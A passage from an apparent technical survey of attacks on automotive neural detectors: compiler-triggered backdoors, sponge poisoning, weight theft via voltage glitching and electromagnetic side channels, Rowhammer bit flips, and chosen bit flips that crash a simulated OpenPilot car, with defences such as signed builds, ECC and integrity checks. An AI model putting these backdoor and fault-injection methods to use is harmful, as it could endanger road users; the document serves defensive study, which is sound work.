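Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured this effect with three widely used compilers: PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime. The outputs of the original and compiled image classifiers differed by at most about one part in a million on both a processor and a graphics card. The predicted labels were the same for all 100 test images in every combination.

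The group then built models that exploit these differences. They split a network in two at an activation layer, where each neuron's output depends on whether its input exceeds a threshold. They adjusted the network so that, when the trigger is present, a tiny numerical change at that layer greatly changes the second half's input. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four detectors found no backdoor. After compilation with official, unmodified compilers, the trigger worked every time on six models. On clean inputs, the compiled and original models always gave the same label.

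Chen, Peng and colleagues also examined 100 popular models with no known tampering and found "natural triggers" for 31 of them. They looked for inputs on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that the compiler's rounding could change which was higher. For a LiDAR detector, a comparable case might be a pedestrian whose score is almost exactly at the cut-off for drawing a box. A detector that is so unsure of a visible pedestrian has a safety problem even without an attacker. The deliberate attack is more worrying because it does not depend on such narrow margins, but it too has only been shown on classifiers and language models.

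### Sponge poisoning

An attacker can also leave the model's answers alone and make them more expensive to compute. Some chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and many neurons output zero for any given input. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, altered the training so that more neurons output a small non-zero number instead. They minimised

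(sum of L over all training samples) − λ × (sum of E over the attacker's samples)

where L is the usual error, E approximates the number of non-zero outputs and λ sets the strength of the attack. Each neuron with output φ contributes φ²/(φ² + σ) to E. For a very small σ, this is 0 when φ is 0 and close to 1 otherwise, so even a faint signal counts almost fully.

The table gives their results for VGG-16 when the attacker controlled 15 per cent of the training updates. "Energy used" is the share of the energy that the chip would need if it did not skip zeros. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits.

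| Dataset | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Energy used, clean → poisoned | Increase in energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% → 87.9% | 69% → 89% | 1.30 times |
| GTSRB | 93.3% → 93.2% | 71% → 96% | 1.35 times |
| CelebA | 77.1% → 79.7% | 63% → 98% | 1.57 times |

On CelebA, the attack cancelled nearly all of the chip's savings while accuracy rose slightly, so an accuracy test would not reveal it. Controlling 5 per cent of the updates worked almost as well as controlling 15 per cent.

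These figures come from a simulator of a zero-skipping chip, not from a physical device, and they measure energy rather than delay. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, note that ordinary software for graphics processors generally does not skip individual zeros, so the attack may achieve little there. The research has also concentrated on images. The survey by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), *Energy-Latency Attacks*, lists six training-stage attacks of this family, all of which used image datasets. Four assume that the attacker controls the whole training process.

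The danger from a slower model depends on the slack, which is the time left between the end of the computation and the deadline. PointPillars takes 18.3 milliseconds per scan at FP16 on a Jetson Orin. If that time rose by the same factor as the energy in the worst case above, it would reach 29 milliseconds, well within a 100-millisecond deadline. On the slower Orin Nano, an increase of just over 20 per cent would miss that deadline. Sustained extra power can also heat a chip until it slows itself down, so a short test may underestimate the delay.

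Gu and colleagues also describe a "sponge backdoor" in an object detector. When the trigger appears, the detector proposes so many boxes that the final step, which discards overlapping ones, takes much longer. Many LiDAR detectors have the same step. A limit on the number of boxes bounds the delay only if it applies before this step. The limit must be high enough that the detector does not drop a real pedestrian at a crowded crossing.

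Cinà and colleagues repaired a poisoned model by training it further with the sign of the energy term reversed. They consider the extra training too expensive for many users, though a large carmaker could probably afford it. Before repairing a model, someone has to notice the problem, which requires a record of how much time and power an unpoisoned model of the same design needs.

### Checking the model that ships

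Some backdoors stay inactive until the model is quantized or compiled. This adds a security reason to test the compiled file itself, at the precision and on the type of chip used in the car. The manufacturer has to repeat the tests for every subnetwork the car may use, and whenever it changes the compiler or its settings.

The computing time is modest. If testers record 200 scans of pedestrians with each of 50 everyday objects, even an Orin Nano, at 12 scans a second, can process all 10,000 in about 14 minutes. Testing six subnetworks of similar speed takes under an hour and a half. Recording and labelling the scans takes far more work, but testers can reuse them for later versions.

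Three further checks protect the steps between training and release. The table shows what each can be expected to detect, given how the attacks work. The studies above did not test these checks on a LiDAR detector.

| Attack | Signatures at each step | Second conversion on a separate server | Comparison of outputs before and after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor in downloaded weights | No | No | No, because both versions have it |
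| Backdoor that quantization or compilation activates | No | No | Only on scans with a trigger-like object |
| Tampered conversion tool | Only if its signature is missing or invalid | Yes, if the second server has a clean copy | Only on scans with a trigger-like object |
| File swapped after conversion and signing | Yes | Yes | Only if the new file behaves differently on the test scans |

In a signed build, each step accepts only signed inputs and signs its own output together with a record of the data, code and settings it used. The manufacturer has to guard the signing keys, restrict access to the build server and require a second person to approve changes. It must also trust the publishers of its tools not to sign malicious code.

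In a reproducible conversion, two servers managed by different people convert the same weights, and the manufacturer compares the resulting files bit by bit. This doubles the computation, but getting identical files is harder. Compilers such as TensorRT time several routines on the chip and keep the fastest, so two builds can differ even when neither server is compromised. Engineers can record the choices from the first build and reuse them in the second, but they must also check that record. Each server also needs its own copy of the tools from a trusted source, since the same malicious package on both would produce the same malicious file.

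Comparing the original and converted models' outputs is the easiest check to set up, and it catches accidental damage such as the collapse of PointPillars' pedestrian score after plain INT8 quantization. But any conversion to 8 bits changes a LiDAR detector's boxes somewhat, so engineers must tolerate some differences, and they can miss a backdoor that affects only rare scenes. The compiler attack changed no labels on clean inputs. The comparison must therefore also include the scans with everyday objects. If both models detect a woman without a suitcase, but the converted model repeatedly misses her when she has one and the original detects her, engineers should hold the release until they can explain the difference.

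## Attackers who can read the deployed model

An attacker who had no part in making a detector can still try to read it, because every car contains a copy.

### Three routes to the model

An attacker can break the computer's protection, measure physical signals the chip gives off, or copy the detector's behaviour by feeding it scans and recording its outputs.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What he gets |
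|---|---|---|
| Breaking the protection | The computer on a workbench and a way around its start-up checks | Files and keys, possibly the exact weights |
| Measuring side channels | The opened computer, the model's architecture and known inputs | Exact weights, a few at a time |
| Copying through queries | A way to feed in scans and record the boxes | A model that behaves similarly but has different weights |

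All three are realistic only for someone who has the right type of car or its computer, but they can publish or sell what they find.

### The break-in at Tesla's Autopilot computer

*Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes an attack on Hardware 4, the computer that Tesla introduced in 2023 for its Autopilot driving assistant. The attack shows how well a real car's computer protects a model, but it provides no evidence about LiDAR detectors because Tesla's system uses cameras instead of LiDAR.

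Hardware 4 uses secure boot. A security processor on the chip stores a fingerprint of Tesla's top-level certificate, which authenticates the keys that sign all later software. At start-up, the processor compares the certificate in external memory with this fingerprint. The group substituted their own certificate and used fault injection, a brief disturbance of the chip's power supply, to make the comparison succeed. The chip then accepted the group's signed software as Tesla's.

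In a test on one chip, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. The test lasted half an hour, at a stated rate of 33.38 attempts a second, so a success took 6.2 seconds on average. An attacker who only wants to read the model needs just one success. If every attempt has the same independent chance, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding within about 18 seconds. This does not include the time needed to open the computer and modify its circuit board, which takes skill. Other chips may behave differently.

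The attack was mostly the same as the group's earlier one on Hardware 3, from 2019, and the group concluded that Tesla had added no new protection against it. The abstract of an earlier talk, the Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), reports that voltage glitching gave the speakers full control of Autopilot's operating system. They could extract code, user data and the unique key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers.

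### How Tesla encrypts the weights

Control of the operating system does not automatically reveal the weights, because Tesla encrypts them separately. Kühnapfel and colleagues reconstructed the process:

1. The car's computer identifies itself to Tesla's servers and requests the key that decrypts the weights.
2. The servers send this weight key in encrypted and signed form.
3. A safety processor on the chip checks the signature and decrypts the weight key. The chip then encrypts it again, using a key of its own, and stores it.
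4. When the neural processor needs the weights, the safety processor recovers the weight key. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, and they never leave it in readable form.

The weak point is the safety processor's ordinary memory, which temporarily holds the weight key in readable form, so software running on that processor can copy the key. The chip's own keys are harder to get because they are stored in key slots, which the cryptographic hardware can use but software cannot read.

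| Key | What it does | The group's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Identifies the computer to Tesla's servers | Recoverable |
| Weight key | Decrypts the neural networks' weights | Recoverable |
| Storage key | Decrypts the computer's flash storage | Possibly recoverable |
| The chip's root, AES and HMAC keys | Protect or generate other keys | Apparently safe |

The slides list the weight key as recoverable but show no decrypted weights. They also do not state whether all cars receive the same weight key. If all cars do, an attacker who opened one computer could decrypt the weights that Tesla sends to every car.

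### An older NVIDIA chip and its successors

Tesla's Autopilot computers from 2016 and 2017, the generation before it switched to its own chips with Hardware 3, used NVIDIA's Tegra X2. Bittner and colleagues broke into that chip in 2021 by inducing a fault that re-enabled a hidden start-up program, which NVIDIA uses for testing and disables in the chips it sells. The first two successes came after about eight hours of automated searching, but once the group knew the right timing, the attack usually took less than two seconds.

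The hidden program runs any code it receives, with the highest privileges and without checking a signature. The group extracted keys through it and concluded that an attacker could use them to decrypt the software that a device maker had added.

Bittner and colleagues found hints of the countermeasures NVIDIA may use in newer Tegra chips. NVIDIA had patented a circuit in which one part of the chip monitors the supply voltage of another and raises an alarm when it drops. The group also found software protections in leaked start-up code for a revised version of the older Tegra X1 that the X2 lacked. Typical software protections include checking an important condition twice and choosing constants so that a few flipped bits cannot turn one valid value into another. The group did not attack the newer chips, so the only support for the claim that these measures work is NVIDIA's own statement. A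 similar attack succeeded against Tesla's own chips, which were newer than the X2.

### Weights that leak while the chip is working

Secure boot and encrypted storage do not protect the weights if they leak while the chip is using them. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from the electromagnetic emissions of two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano.

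The attack exploits the way a chip adds up a layer's output. The chip multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running total in a register, a small storage cell. When a new total replaces the old one, some of the register's bits flip, and the number of flips slightly affects the emission. Suppose the register holds 12 and the next input is 3. If the next weight is 2, the total becomes 18 and four bits flip. If the weight is 1, the total becomes 15 and two bits flip. A single measurement is too noisy to distinguish these cases, so the attacker records the emission for many known inputs. The attacker predicts the flips for each possible weight and keeps the weight whose predictions best match the recordings.

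| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision of the weights | FP16 | INT8 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 from two layers | 316 from one layer |
| Most recordings needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to make the recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The target was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters, so the group recovered only a small part of it. They wrote that extracting the whole model was beyond their computing resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state. Extracting a million weights at six minutes each would take more than 11 years on one machine, or about four days on 1,000 machines.

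INT8 makes the deeper layers much harder to attack. In those layers, the chip adds four products at a time, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Inputs that set three of the four products to zero would avoid this, but Horvath and colleagues did not establish that an attacker can arrange such inputs for deeper layers.

The attacker also has to know the architecture. The group removed the device's heatsink and used an identical device to learn where and when the weights leak. In a car, other programs may share the graphics processor and add noise. The LiDAR detector PointPillars also discards points at random when a scan exceeds its limits, so an attacker would not know the exact input. The attacker could probably avoid this by using scans sparse enough to stay within those limits.

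NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. A carmaker cannot follow this advice once it has sold the car.

The technique is improving. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Orin Nano's tensor cores, the specialised units that larger networks use for most of their arithmetic. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. In one example, combining several signals from the same recording cut the recordings needed to about 10,000. They also detected emissions from a desktop graphics card running a language model one metre away, through glass. However, detecting a signal that depends on the weights is much easier than extracting them, and the card was in the open rather than in a sealed computer inside a moving car.

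### Copying a detector through queries

In the third route, the attacker feeds scans to the detector and uses the boxes it returns as labels to train a surrogate model. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025), a review, describes a pioneering attack of this kind on online machine-learning services. The attacker trained the surrogate on artificial inputs, then used it to prepare inputs that fooled the original model. Other methods calculate some of the model's weights directly from its outputs.

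Most research on this route concerns models that customers use over the internet. Horvath and colleagues note in *Kraken* that the provider of such a service can limit the number of queries or make the answers less precise. A carmaker cannot make the detector's bounding boxes less precise without making the car less safe, and it cannot easily limit queries because the detector has to process every scan. At 10 scans a second, an attacker with the computer on a workbench could collect labels for 864,000 scans a day, more than 200 times the number in KITTI's usual training set.

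An attacker who wants to copy the detector by querying it first needs a way to feed it digital scans and read the boxes it outputs. Car owners don't normally have this access, but an attacker could get it by breaking into the onboard computer. If he controls the operating system but cannot read the protected memory, he may still be able to run the detector and train a copy on its output. Encrypting the weights would not prevent this.

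### What the weights are worth

An attacker who has the exact weights can use gradients to design an object that hides a pedestrian from the model, and can test thousands of shapes on a rented server before building one. The object should work against every car with the same software version.

The weights are also valuable to a competitor, because producing them takes expensive driving data, labelling and training. *Kraken*, by Horvath and colleagues, points out that if a company has adapted a public model by changing only a small set of weights, a thief needs to steal only that set.

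It is easy to accept that the weights have commercial value. It is less clear how much they help an attacker hide an object from a LiDAR, because the attacker could prepare the attack on a surrogate model instead. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*. They placed a virtual sphere on the roofs of cars in KITTI scans, let the attack adjust its shape, and measured what share of its 3D average precision each detector lost. The white-box column of the table gives the better of two versions of the attack, and the surrogate column gives the result with the most effective surrogate.

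| Detector | Plain sphere | White-box attack | Surrogate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26.3% | 44.3% | 47.4% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.5% | 17.9% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 15.6% |
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 37.3% | 16.5% |

Against PointRCNN, which works on raw points, almost all of the optimised shape's advantage over a plain sphere depended on having the weights. The weights also helped considerably against Voxel R-CNN and PV-RCNN. Against PointPillars and SECOND, optimising the shape on the surrogate worked slightly better than optimising it on the real model. Keeping weights secret may therefore do little to stop this kind of attack on PointPillars, which is a common choice for small onboard computers.

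The surrogate attack still needed the target's outputs, because it kept a change to the shape only if the change also worked on the target. But when the group tried shapes prepared on PointRCNN against PointPillars without this feedback, one version reduced PointPillars' precision by 57.3 per cent, more than the white-box attack did. An attacker with full knowledge could use the same shape, so he should never do worse. The white-box search evidently missed better solutions, so the figures understate what an attacker who has the weights can do.

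These results are for cars, with simulated echoes and all brightness values set to zero. The percentages measure loss of precision, not the share of cars that disappear. Comparing the columns is more informative than looking at individual percentages.

Other studies also find that surrogates can work well. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) mapped which parts of an object matter most to a detector and used the maps to decide where to disturb the scan. Attacks on SECOND succeeded in 94.8 per cent of cases when they used maps made with PointPillars, compared with 88.1 per cent when they used SECOND's own maps. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) found very little difference between white-box and black-box attacks on a version of PIXOR, the bird's-eye-view detector. *LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reported success rates of up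 to 90 per cent for a black-box attack on three detectors, including PointPillars.

Many of these experiments trained the surrogate and the target model on the same public dataset. An outsider attacking a carmaker's privately trained detector would not have that advantage. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) treats attacks prepared on a model from another domain as a separate category. An attacker who trained a surrogate on the real detector's outputs would avoid much of this disadvantage.

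### The dispute over secrecy

Keeping a model secret protects its commercial value, whatever the model. If the results of Cheng and colleagues hold outside their simulation, secrecy improves safety more for a detector like PointRCNN than for one like PointPillars.

Researchers who break into these computers argue that the same protection shuts out people with legitimate questions. *Back in the Driver's Seat* points out that it denies third parties access to camera recordings and other sensor data that could help explain a crash. Kühnapfel and colleagues say it also hinders checks for privacy violations and for weaknesses in the neural networks, and they warn that opportunities for such independent analysis are shrinking as protection improves. The researchers' own work depends on this access, and neither presentation includes a response from Tesla.

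The two sides are partly talking about different data. To find out why a car hit a woman on a crossing, an investigator needs the scans, bounding boxes and braking commands from the seconds before the impact. A manufacturer can release these without revealing the model's weights if different keys protect the recordings and the model. The investigator may also want to run the same scans through the same software version, perhaps with the woman's position shifted by half a metre. The manufacturer could allow this on a sealed computer that returns only the bounding boxes.

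Keeping a model's weights secret makes independent security testing harder. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a test framework for LiDAR models, uses white-box attacks to estimate the upper limit of the risk and black-box attacks as the more realistic case. A tester without the weights can run only the black-box attacks and may miss the worst failures. Manufacturers can run white-box tests themselves, but then the public has to trust their reports. A laboratory bound by a confidentiality agreement could check the results, but someone might also steal the model from the laboratory.

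### Defences and their limits

Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend using hardware key slots wherever possible, so that no processor ever holds a readable key in its memory. If the weight key in the Tesla case had gone directly into such a slot, an attacker could not simply have copied it. Software that controls the processor might still instruct the hardware to decrypt data, because a key slot does not verify who is using the key.

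Protected memory keeps decrypted weights away from the operating system. This helps against an attacker who has broken secure boot, as long as he cannot also change the rules that protect the memory. It does not stop the measurements in *BarraCUDA*, which assumes that all the device's software is secure. The chip still has to calculate with the real weights, which produces the emissions being measured.

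Shielding can weaken that emission. A chip can also hide the link between emission and weights by shuffling the order of its multiplications or mixing random values into them. Horvath and colleagues warn that mixing in random values slows the network down, perhaps too much for a real-time system. Their attack would also be harder if the running total started from an unknown number instead of zero.

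Glitch detectors are meant to stop the break-in by shutting the chip down when its supply voltage behaves oddly. Bittner and colleagues consider them promising but caution that some disturbances may be too subtle for a given detector to catch but still cause an error. Attackers can also induce faults with electromagnetic pulses, which need no contact with the power supply. The group therefore recommends combining detectors with software that repeats critical checks. For chips already in use, NVIDIA suggested covering the circuit board with tough resin and metal shields. But a determined attacker can move the chip to another board, and has to do this only once to read the model.

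Retraining a detector changes its weights, but this gives only limited protection against an attacker who has stolen the old ones. The old version has the same architecture as the new one and has probably learned from much of the same data, so it should be an unusually good surrogate for developing attacks on the new one. A manufacturer that discovers a theft should therefore test the next version against attacks developed on the stolen one.

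## Attackers who can change the deployed model

An attacker who breaks into the onboard computer to copy the detector can often also alter it. The attacker can replace the model file, which the computer loads every time it starts, or change the weights in memory while the car is driving.

### Replacing the file

An attacker who replaces the model file can install any model, including the original with a backdoor added, and the change survives a restart. He might send the file to many cars through a compromised update server, or write it to a single car after gaining root access (full control of the operating system). The fault injection against Tesla's Autopilot computer shows one way to get that access, and flaws in start-up software offer another. heise online's *AI platforms* reports a vulnerability in NVIDIA's Jetson and IGX Orin computers that, in the worst case, lets someone with physical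 access run malicious code. NVIDIA has released updates.

Checking signatures does not stop an attacker who installs an old release, because every past release carries a genuine signature. The attacker could bring back start-up software with a known flaw, or a detector that the manufacturer withdrew because it missed people with umbrellas. To prevent such a rollback, the manufacturer puts a version number inside the signed package, and the chip keeps a counter that can only go up. The computer refuses any package with a number below the counter. This check takes almost no time, but it has to cover the model file as well as the operating system. If a new detector turns out worse than the old one, the manufacturer cannot simply reinstall the old package and has to release the old detector again under a higher number.

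### Where a hardware attacker can interfere

Lee and colleagues sort hardware attackers by whether they can reach the memory outside the chip, the chip itself, or its design and manufacture.

A detector's weights rarely fit in the processor's own memory, so they are stored in DRAM, the computer's main memory, which holds each bit as an electrical charge. Someone who has opened the computer can flip bits in DRAM with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse, or tap the connection to the processor and change the data in transit. The Rowhammer attack needs no physical access. A program accesses certain rows of memory so often that charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows, flipping some of their bits.

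An attacker who can reach the processor can make it miscalculate by injecting faults through its clock or power supply. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, glitches in 0.1 per cent of clock cycles significantly reduced a neural network's accuracy, even though the attacker knew nothing about the model. The experiment targeted a reconfigurable chip (an FPGA), not a car's processor.

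A hardware trojan is a circuit that an attacker secretly adds to a chip during design or manufacture. This is possible because chip designers use circuit blocks from other companies and have outside factories make the chips. Most trojans stay inactive until a rare trigger occurs, such as a particular input to the network, so factory tests are unlikely to activate them. Once active, a trojan can change weights, falsify calculations or alter intermediate results on their way to memory. Checking the model file does not reveal the trojan, because the file is unaltered. However, the attacker needs a position in the chip's supply chain, which almost no car owner has.

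### What one flipped bit does to a weight

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its size is

1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

The weight 0.1 is about 1.6 × 2⁻⁴, so the computer stores the exponent as 123, or 01111011 in binary. Flipping the first of these eight bits adds 128 to the exponent and multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by less than 10⁻⁸.

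An INT8 model stores the same weight, 0.1, as a whole number of steps. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.635, the step size is 0.005, so 0.1 is stored as 20, or 00010100 in binary. The top bit of a signed 8-bit number counts as −128, so flipping it changes 20 to −108, and the weight becomes −0.54.

| Format | Bit flipped | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Top exponent bit | 0.1 | 3.4 × 10³⁷ |
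| FP16 | Top exponent bit | 0.1 | About 6,550 |
| INT8 | Top bit | 0.1 | −0.54 |

One bit flip changes the INT8 weight by 0.64, about the size of the largest weight in the layer, so the damage is limited. But an INT8 model usually stores its step sizes as floating-point numbers, and flipping an exponent bit in a step size rescales every weight that uses it.

An attacker can also make up for the smaller effect by flipping several carefully chosen bits. Lee and colleagues cite a method that uses gradients to find the most harmful bits in a quantized network and reduces its accuracy to that of random guessing with 10 to 20 flips. In another attack they describe, 30 flips made an image detector report a chair where it had found a person and a horse. Both methods require knowing the model's architecture and weights, which is another reason to keep the weights secret. Random flips usually do much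 less damage, because neural networks tolerate small random errors in most of their weights.

### A backdoor made by one bit

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, claim that one flipped bit is sufficient to plant a backdoor in a neural network.

As a simplified example, suppose one neuron near the end of a detector is almost always at zero, and the pedestrian score includes that neuron's output times −0.1. Flipping the exponent bit worth 4 raises the stored exponent from 123 to 127 and changes the weight to −1.6. On ordinary scans, the score doesn't change because the neuron's output is still zero. But if the attacker finds an object that drives the output to 5, the neuron lowers the score by 8 instead of 0.5.

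The attacker needs the weights to find such a neuron and design the object. They also need a memory cell that flips in the right direction at exactly the right place, which is harder to find than just any harmful bit.

### Bit flips on a graphics card

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 graphics memory. The memory has a built-in defence that tracks up to 16 heavily used rows in each section of the memory, called a bank, and refreshes the neighbouring rows. The attack overwhelmed this defence by using more rows than it could track, and flipped eight bits across the four banks targeted.

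The attacker shares the card with a victim and can run ordinary programs on it. The researchers arranged for the victim's model to be stored in memory that included a cell they knew would flip. They tried four of the eight flips on five image classifiers with FP16 weights and made 50 attempts for each model, which took about half an hour.

Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight. In the most damaging attempts, these reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, depending on the classifier. ResNet50's accuracy, for example, fell from 80.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent or less. The other two flips hit fraction bits and changed average accuracy by only about 0.02 points. None of the eight flips could have hit the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight. The group found no flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre processor with a different type of memory.

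These experiments ran with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits with each block of data so that the memory system can correct one wrong bit per block and detect two. On the A6000, it took up about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. Lin and colleagues concluded that ECC could stop their attack with a reasonable loss of memory and speed.

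### Error correction against stronger attacks

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overturned that conclusion about a year later. Its attack accesses the decoy rows, which distract the built-in defence, much less often than the rows that cause flips. With ECC off, this produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Across four models of workstation card, 387 of the 16-byte blocks that ECC is thought to protect had two flipped bits, and two blocks had three.

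ECC can detect two bit flips in a block but not repair them. With ECC on, the A6000 suffered about one such error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. With three flips, ECC may "correct" the block to a wrong value without reporting an error. The group found one such case with ECC on and used it to gain root access to the host computer. Finding suitable memory cells took about four days, and the attack then gained control of the memory in less than two minutes.

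If the same thing happened in a car, even the detected errors would matter, because the detector would stop working until the computer restarted and the car would need another way to stop safely.

An attacker can also sabotage a model without changing its weights. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses bit flips to corrupt the tables that determine which program may use which part of the card's memory, giving the attacker access to all of it. The group then changed a single branch in the code of a standard mathematics library, which reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80 per cent to zero. A defence that inspected only the weights would have missed this change. The attack assumes that ECC is off, which was the default at two cloud providers the group checked.

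NVIDIA's guidance, updated in August 2026, recommends ECC together with an input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), which restricts the parts of main memory that a device can access. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, relayed this guidance to its members. According to OSG, ECC alone should not count as complete protection, and a driver update does not fully solve the problem.

### Would it work in a car?

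None of these experiments used an embedded driving computer. GPUThor also caused no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards the group tried, or on cards with HBM or GDDR6X memory. Tom's Hardware reports that another 2026 team found most of 25 GDDR6 cards vulnerable but could not compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

NVIDIA's embedded computers use LPDDR, a low-power memory that is not immune to Rowhammer. The GPUHammer paper cites earlier work in which 4,800 accesses to a row were enough to flip a bit in LPDDR4, compared with about 12,300 on the A6000. It also cites an attack that used the built-in graphics processor in phones to flip bits in shared memory. Only a test on a given driving computer can show whether a program can access its memory fast enough and get past the memory's defences.

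Some embedded computers lack ECC. According to a reply in the thread *Do Jeston series have error correction code (ECC)?* on NVIDIA's developer forum, only the industrial version of the Jetson AGX Orin supports it for DRAM. The reply does not cover the DRIVE computers that NVIDIA sells for cars.

Getting access is a bigger obstacle to a Rowhammer attack than the type of memory. Anyone can rent time on a graphics card in a data centre, but a carmaker does not let strangers run programs next to the detector. An intruder with root access has little use for Rowhammer because they can overwrite the weights directly. Rowhammer would mainly help someone who had taken over a program with few privileges, such as a media player that shared the chip. Bit flips benefit that attacker because the stored model file still passes its signature check and a restart removes the altered weights.

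### Random and chosen faults on the road

Cosmic rays and low supply voltages also flip bits in memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such accidents with deliberate attacks in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They flipped bits in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and let it drive in a simulator. OpenPilot's main network uses a camera, radar and satellite positioning to predict lanes, other vehicles and the car's own path. In each scenario, the car started at 35 miles an hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle.

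For the deliberate attack, the group ranked each weight w by the score (g × w)², where g is the gradient of the error in the predicted path. They tried flipping bits in each of the top 100 weights and kept the flip that pushed the predicted path furthest in the desired direction, such as forwards or to the left. They then repeated the search to find a second bit. In some runs they activated the flips at a random time, and in others they waited for a dangerous moment, such as when the car was close to the vehicle ahead and approaching it.

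The table gives the share of simulated drives that ended in a collision, in per cent.

| Two flipped bits | Timing | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Random weights | Random | 0 | 0 |
| Random weights | Dangerous moment | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice among the 20 most important weights | Random | 3.0 | 0 |
| Random choice among the 20 most important weights | Dangerous moment | 1.5 | 0 |
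| Chosen by the search | Random | 21.5 | 59.0 |
| Chosen by the search | Dangerous moment | 24.5 | 61.0 |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. Flipping chosen bits at random times raised the total collision rate from zero to 80.5 per cent, and waiting for a dangerous moment added only 5 percentage points. Better timing did cut the average time to a collision from 6.9 to 5.1 seconds. When the flips steered the car to the right, it reached a hazardous state after 1.3 seconds on average, which leaves a human driver little time to react.

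Part of the difference may come from the type of bit. The comparison methods flipped only sign bits, while the search could also choose exponent bits, which change a weight much more. Even after a few hundred drives without a collision, the true collision rate for random flips could be about 1 per cent per fault, which would matter in a large fleet.

Zhao and colleagues focus on double flips because standard ECC cannot correct two wrong bits in the same block, but their search does not require both bits to be in one block. ECC corrects both bits if they are in different blocks and raises an alarm if they are in the same block. The high collision rates therefore apply most directly to a computer without ECC. The group also inserted the flips in software, so the experiment measures the effects of chosen faults, not how easily an attacker could cause them.

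A later version of OpenPilot, with a redesigned network and FP16 weights, was also vulnerable. In two scenarios, 27.5 per cent of drives with bit flips intended to make the car accelerate ended in a forward collision, compared with none of the drives without faults.

### What this implies for LiDAR detectors

None of the experiments above flipped bits in a point-cloud detector, but the structure of PointPillars suggests where the damage would appear. Its small PointNet applies the same weights to every pillar, so a harmful flip there could affect the whole scene. The PointNet also keeps only the largest value from the points in a pillar, so one inflated output could mask the others.

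Because the detection head scores each class separately, a bit flip there could be more selective, lowering every pedestrian score while barely changing the scores for cars. If a distant pedestrian scores only just above the cut-off, a modest drop would be enough to make the detector miss her.

Researchers could test these predictions without attacking any hardware. They could search for the two bits that lower pedestrian scores most, flip them in a copy of the model file, and run that copy in a simulator with a tracker and a planner. This would show how much damage an attacker could do with two flips and whether the search works as well on INT8 weights.

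### Detecting and repairing changed weights

ECC is still worth having because it corrects single flips and makes an attack much harder. If it slowed a driving computer by 10 per cent, the worst case on the A6000, PointPillars at FP16 on a Jetson Orin would take 20.1 milliseconds per scan instead of 18.3. On the slower Orin Nano, the time would rise from about 83 to 92 milliseconds, taking half of the 17 milliseconds left before the next scan. Software can also monitor the count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may reveal an attack. In the GPUThor experiments, however, the card's counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors.

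An integrity check compares the weights in memory with fingerprints that the manufacturer calculated before release. To save time, engineers may spread the check over several scans. If the computer checks a tenth of the weights during each scan, at 10 scans a second, a flipped bit can go unnoticed for up to one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. This may be fast enough to protect a pedestrian who is visible from 48 metres away, but not one who steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead. The check must also cover step sizes and program code, because GPUBreach attacked the mathematics library. It should run on a separate processor so that an intruder with root access cannot switch it off.

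Redundant computation means running the detector twice and comparing the boxes. Two FP16 runs fit within 100 milliseconds on the Jetson Orin, where they take about 37, but not on the Orin Nano, where they take about 167. Each run needs its own copy of the weights in a different part of memory, or both will make the same mistake. Protection against hardware trojans requires a second chip with a different design and supply chain, because comparing two chips of the same type would not expose a trojan that both contained.

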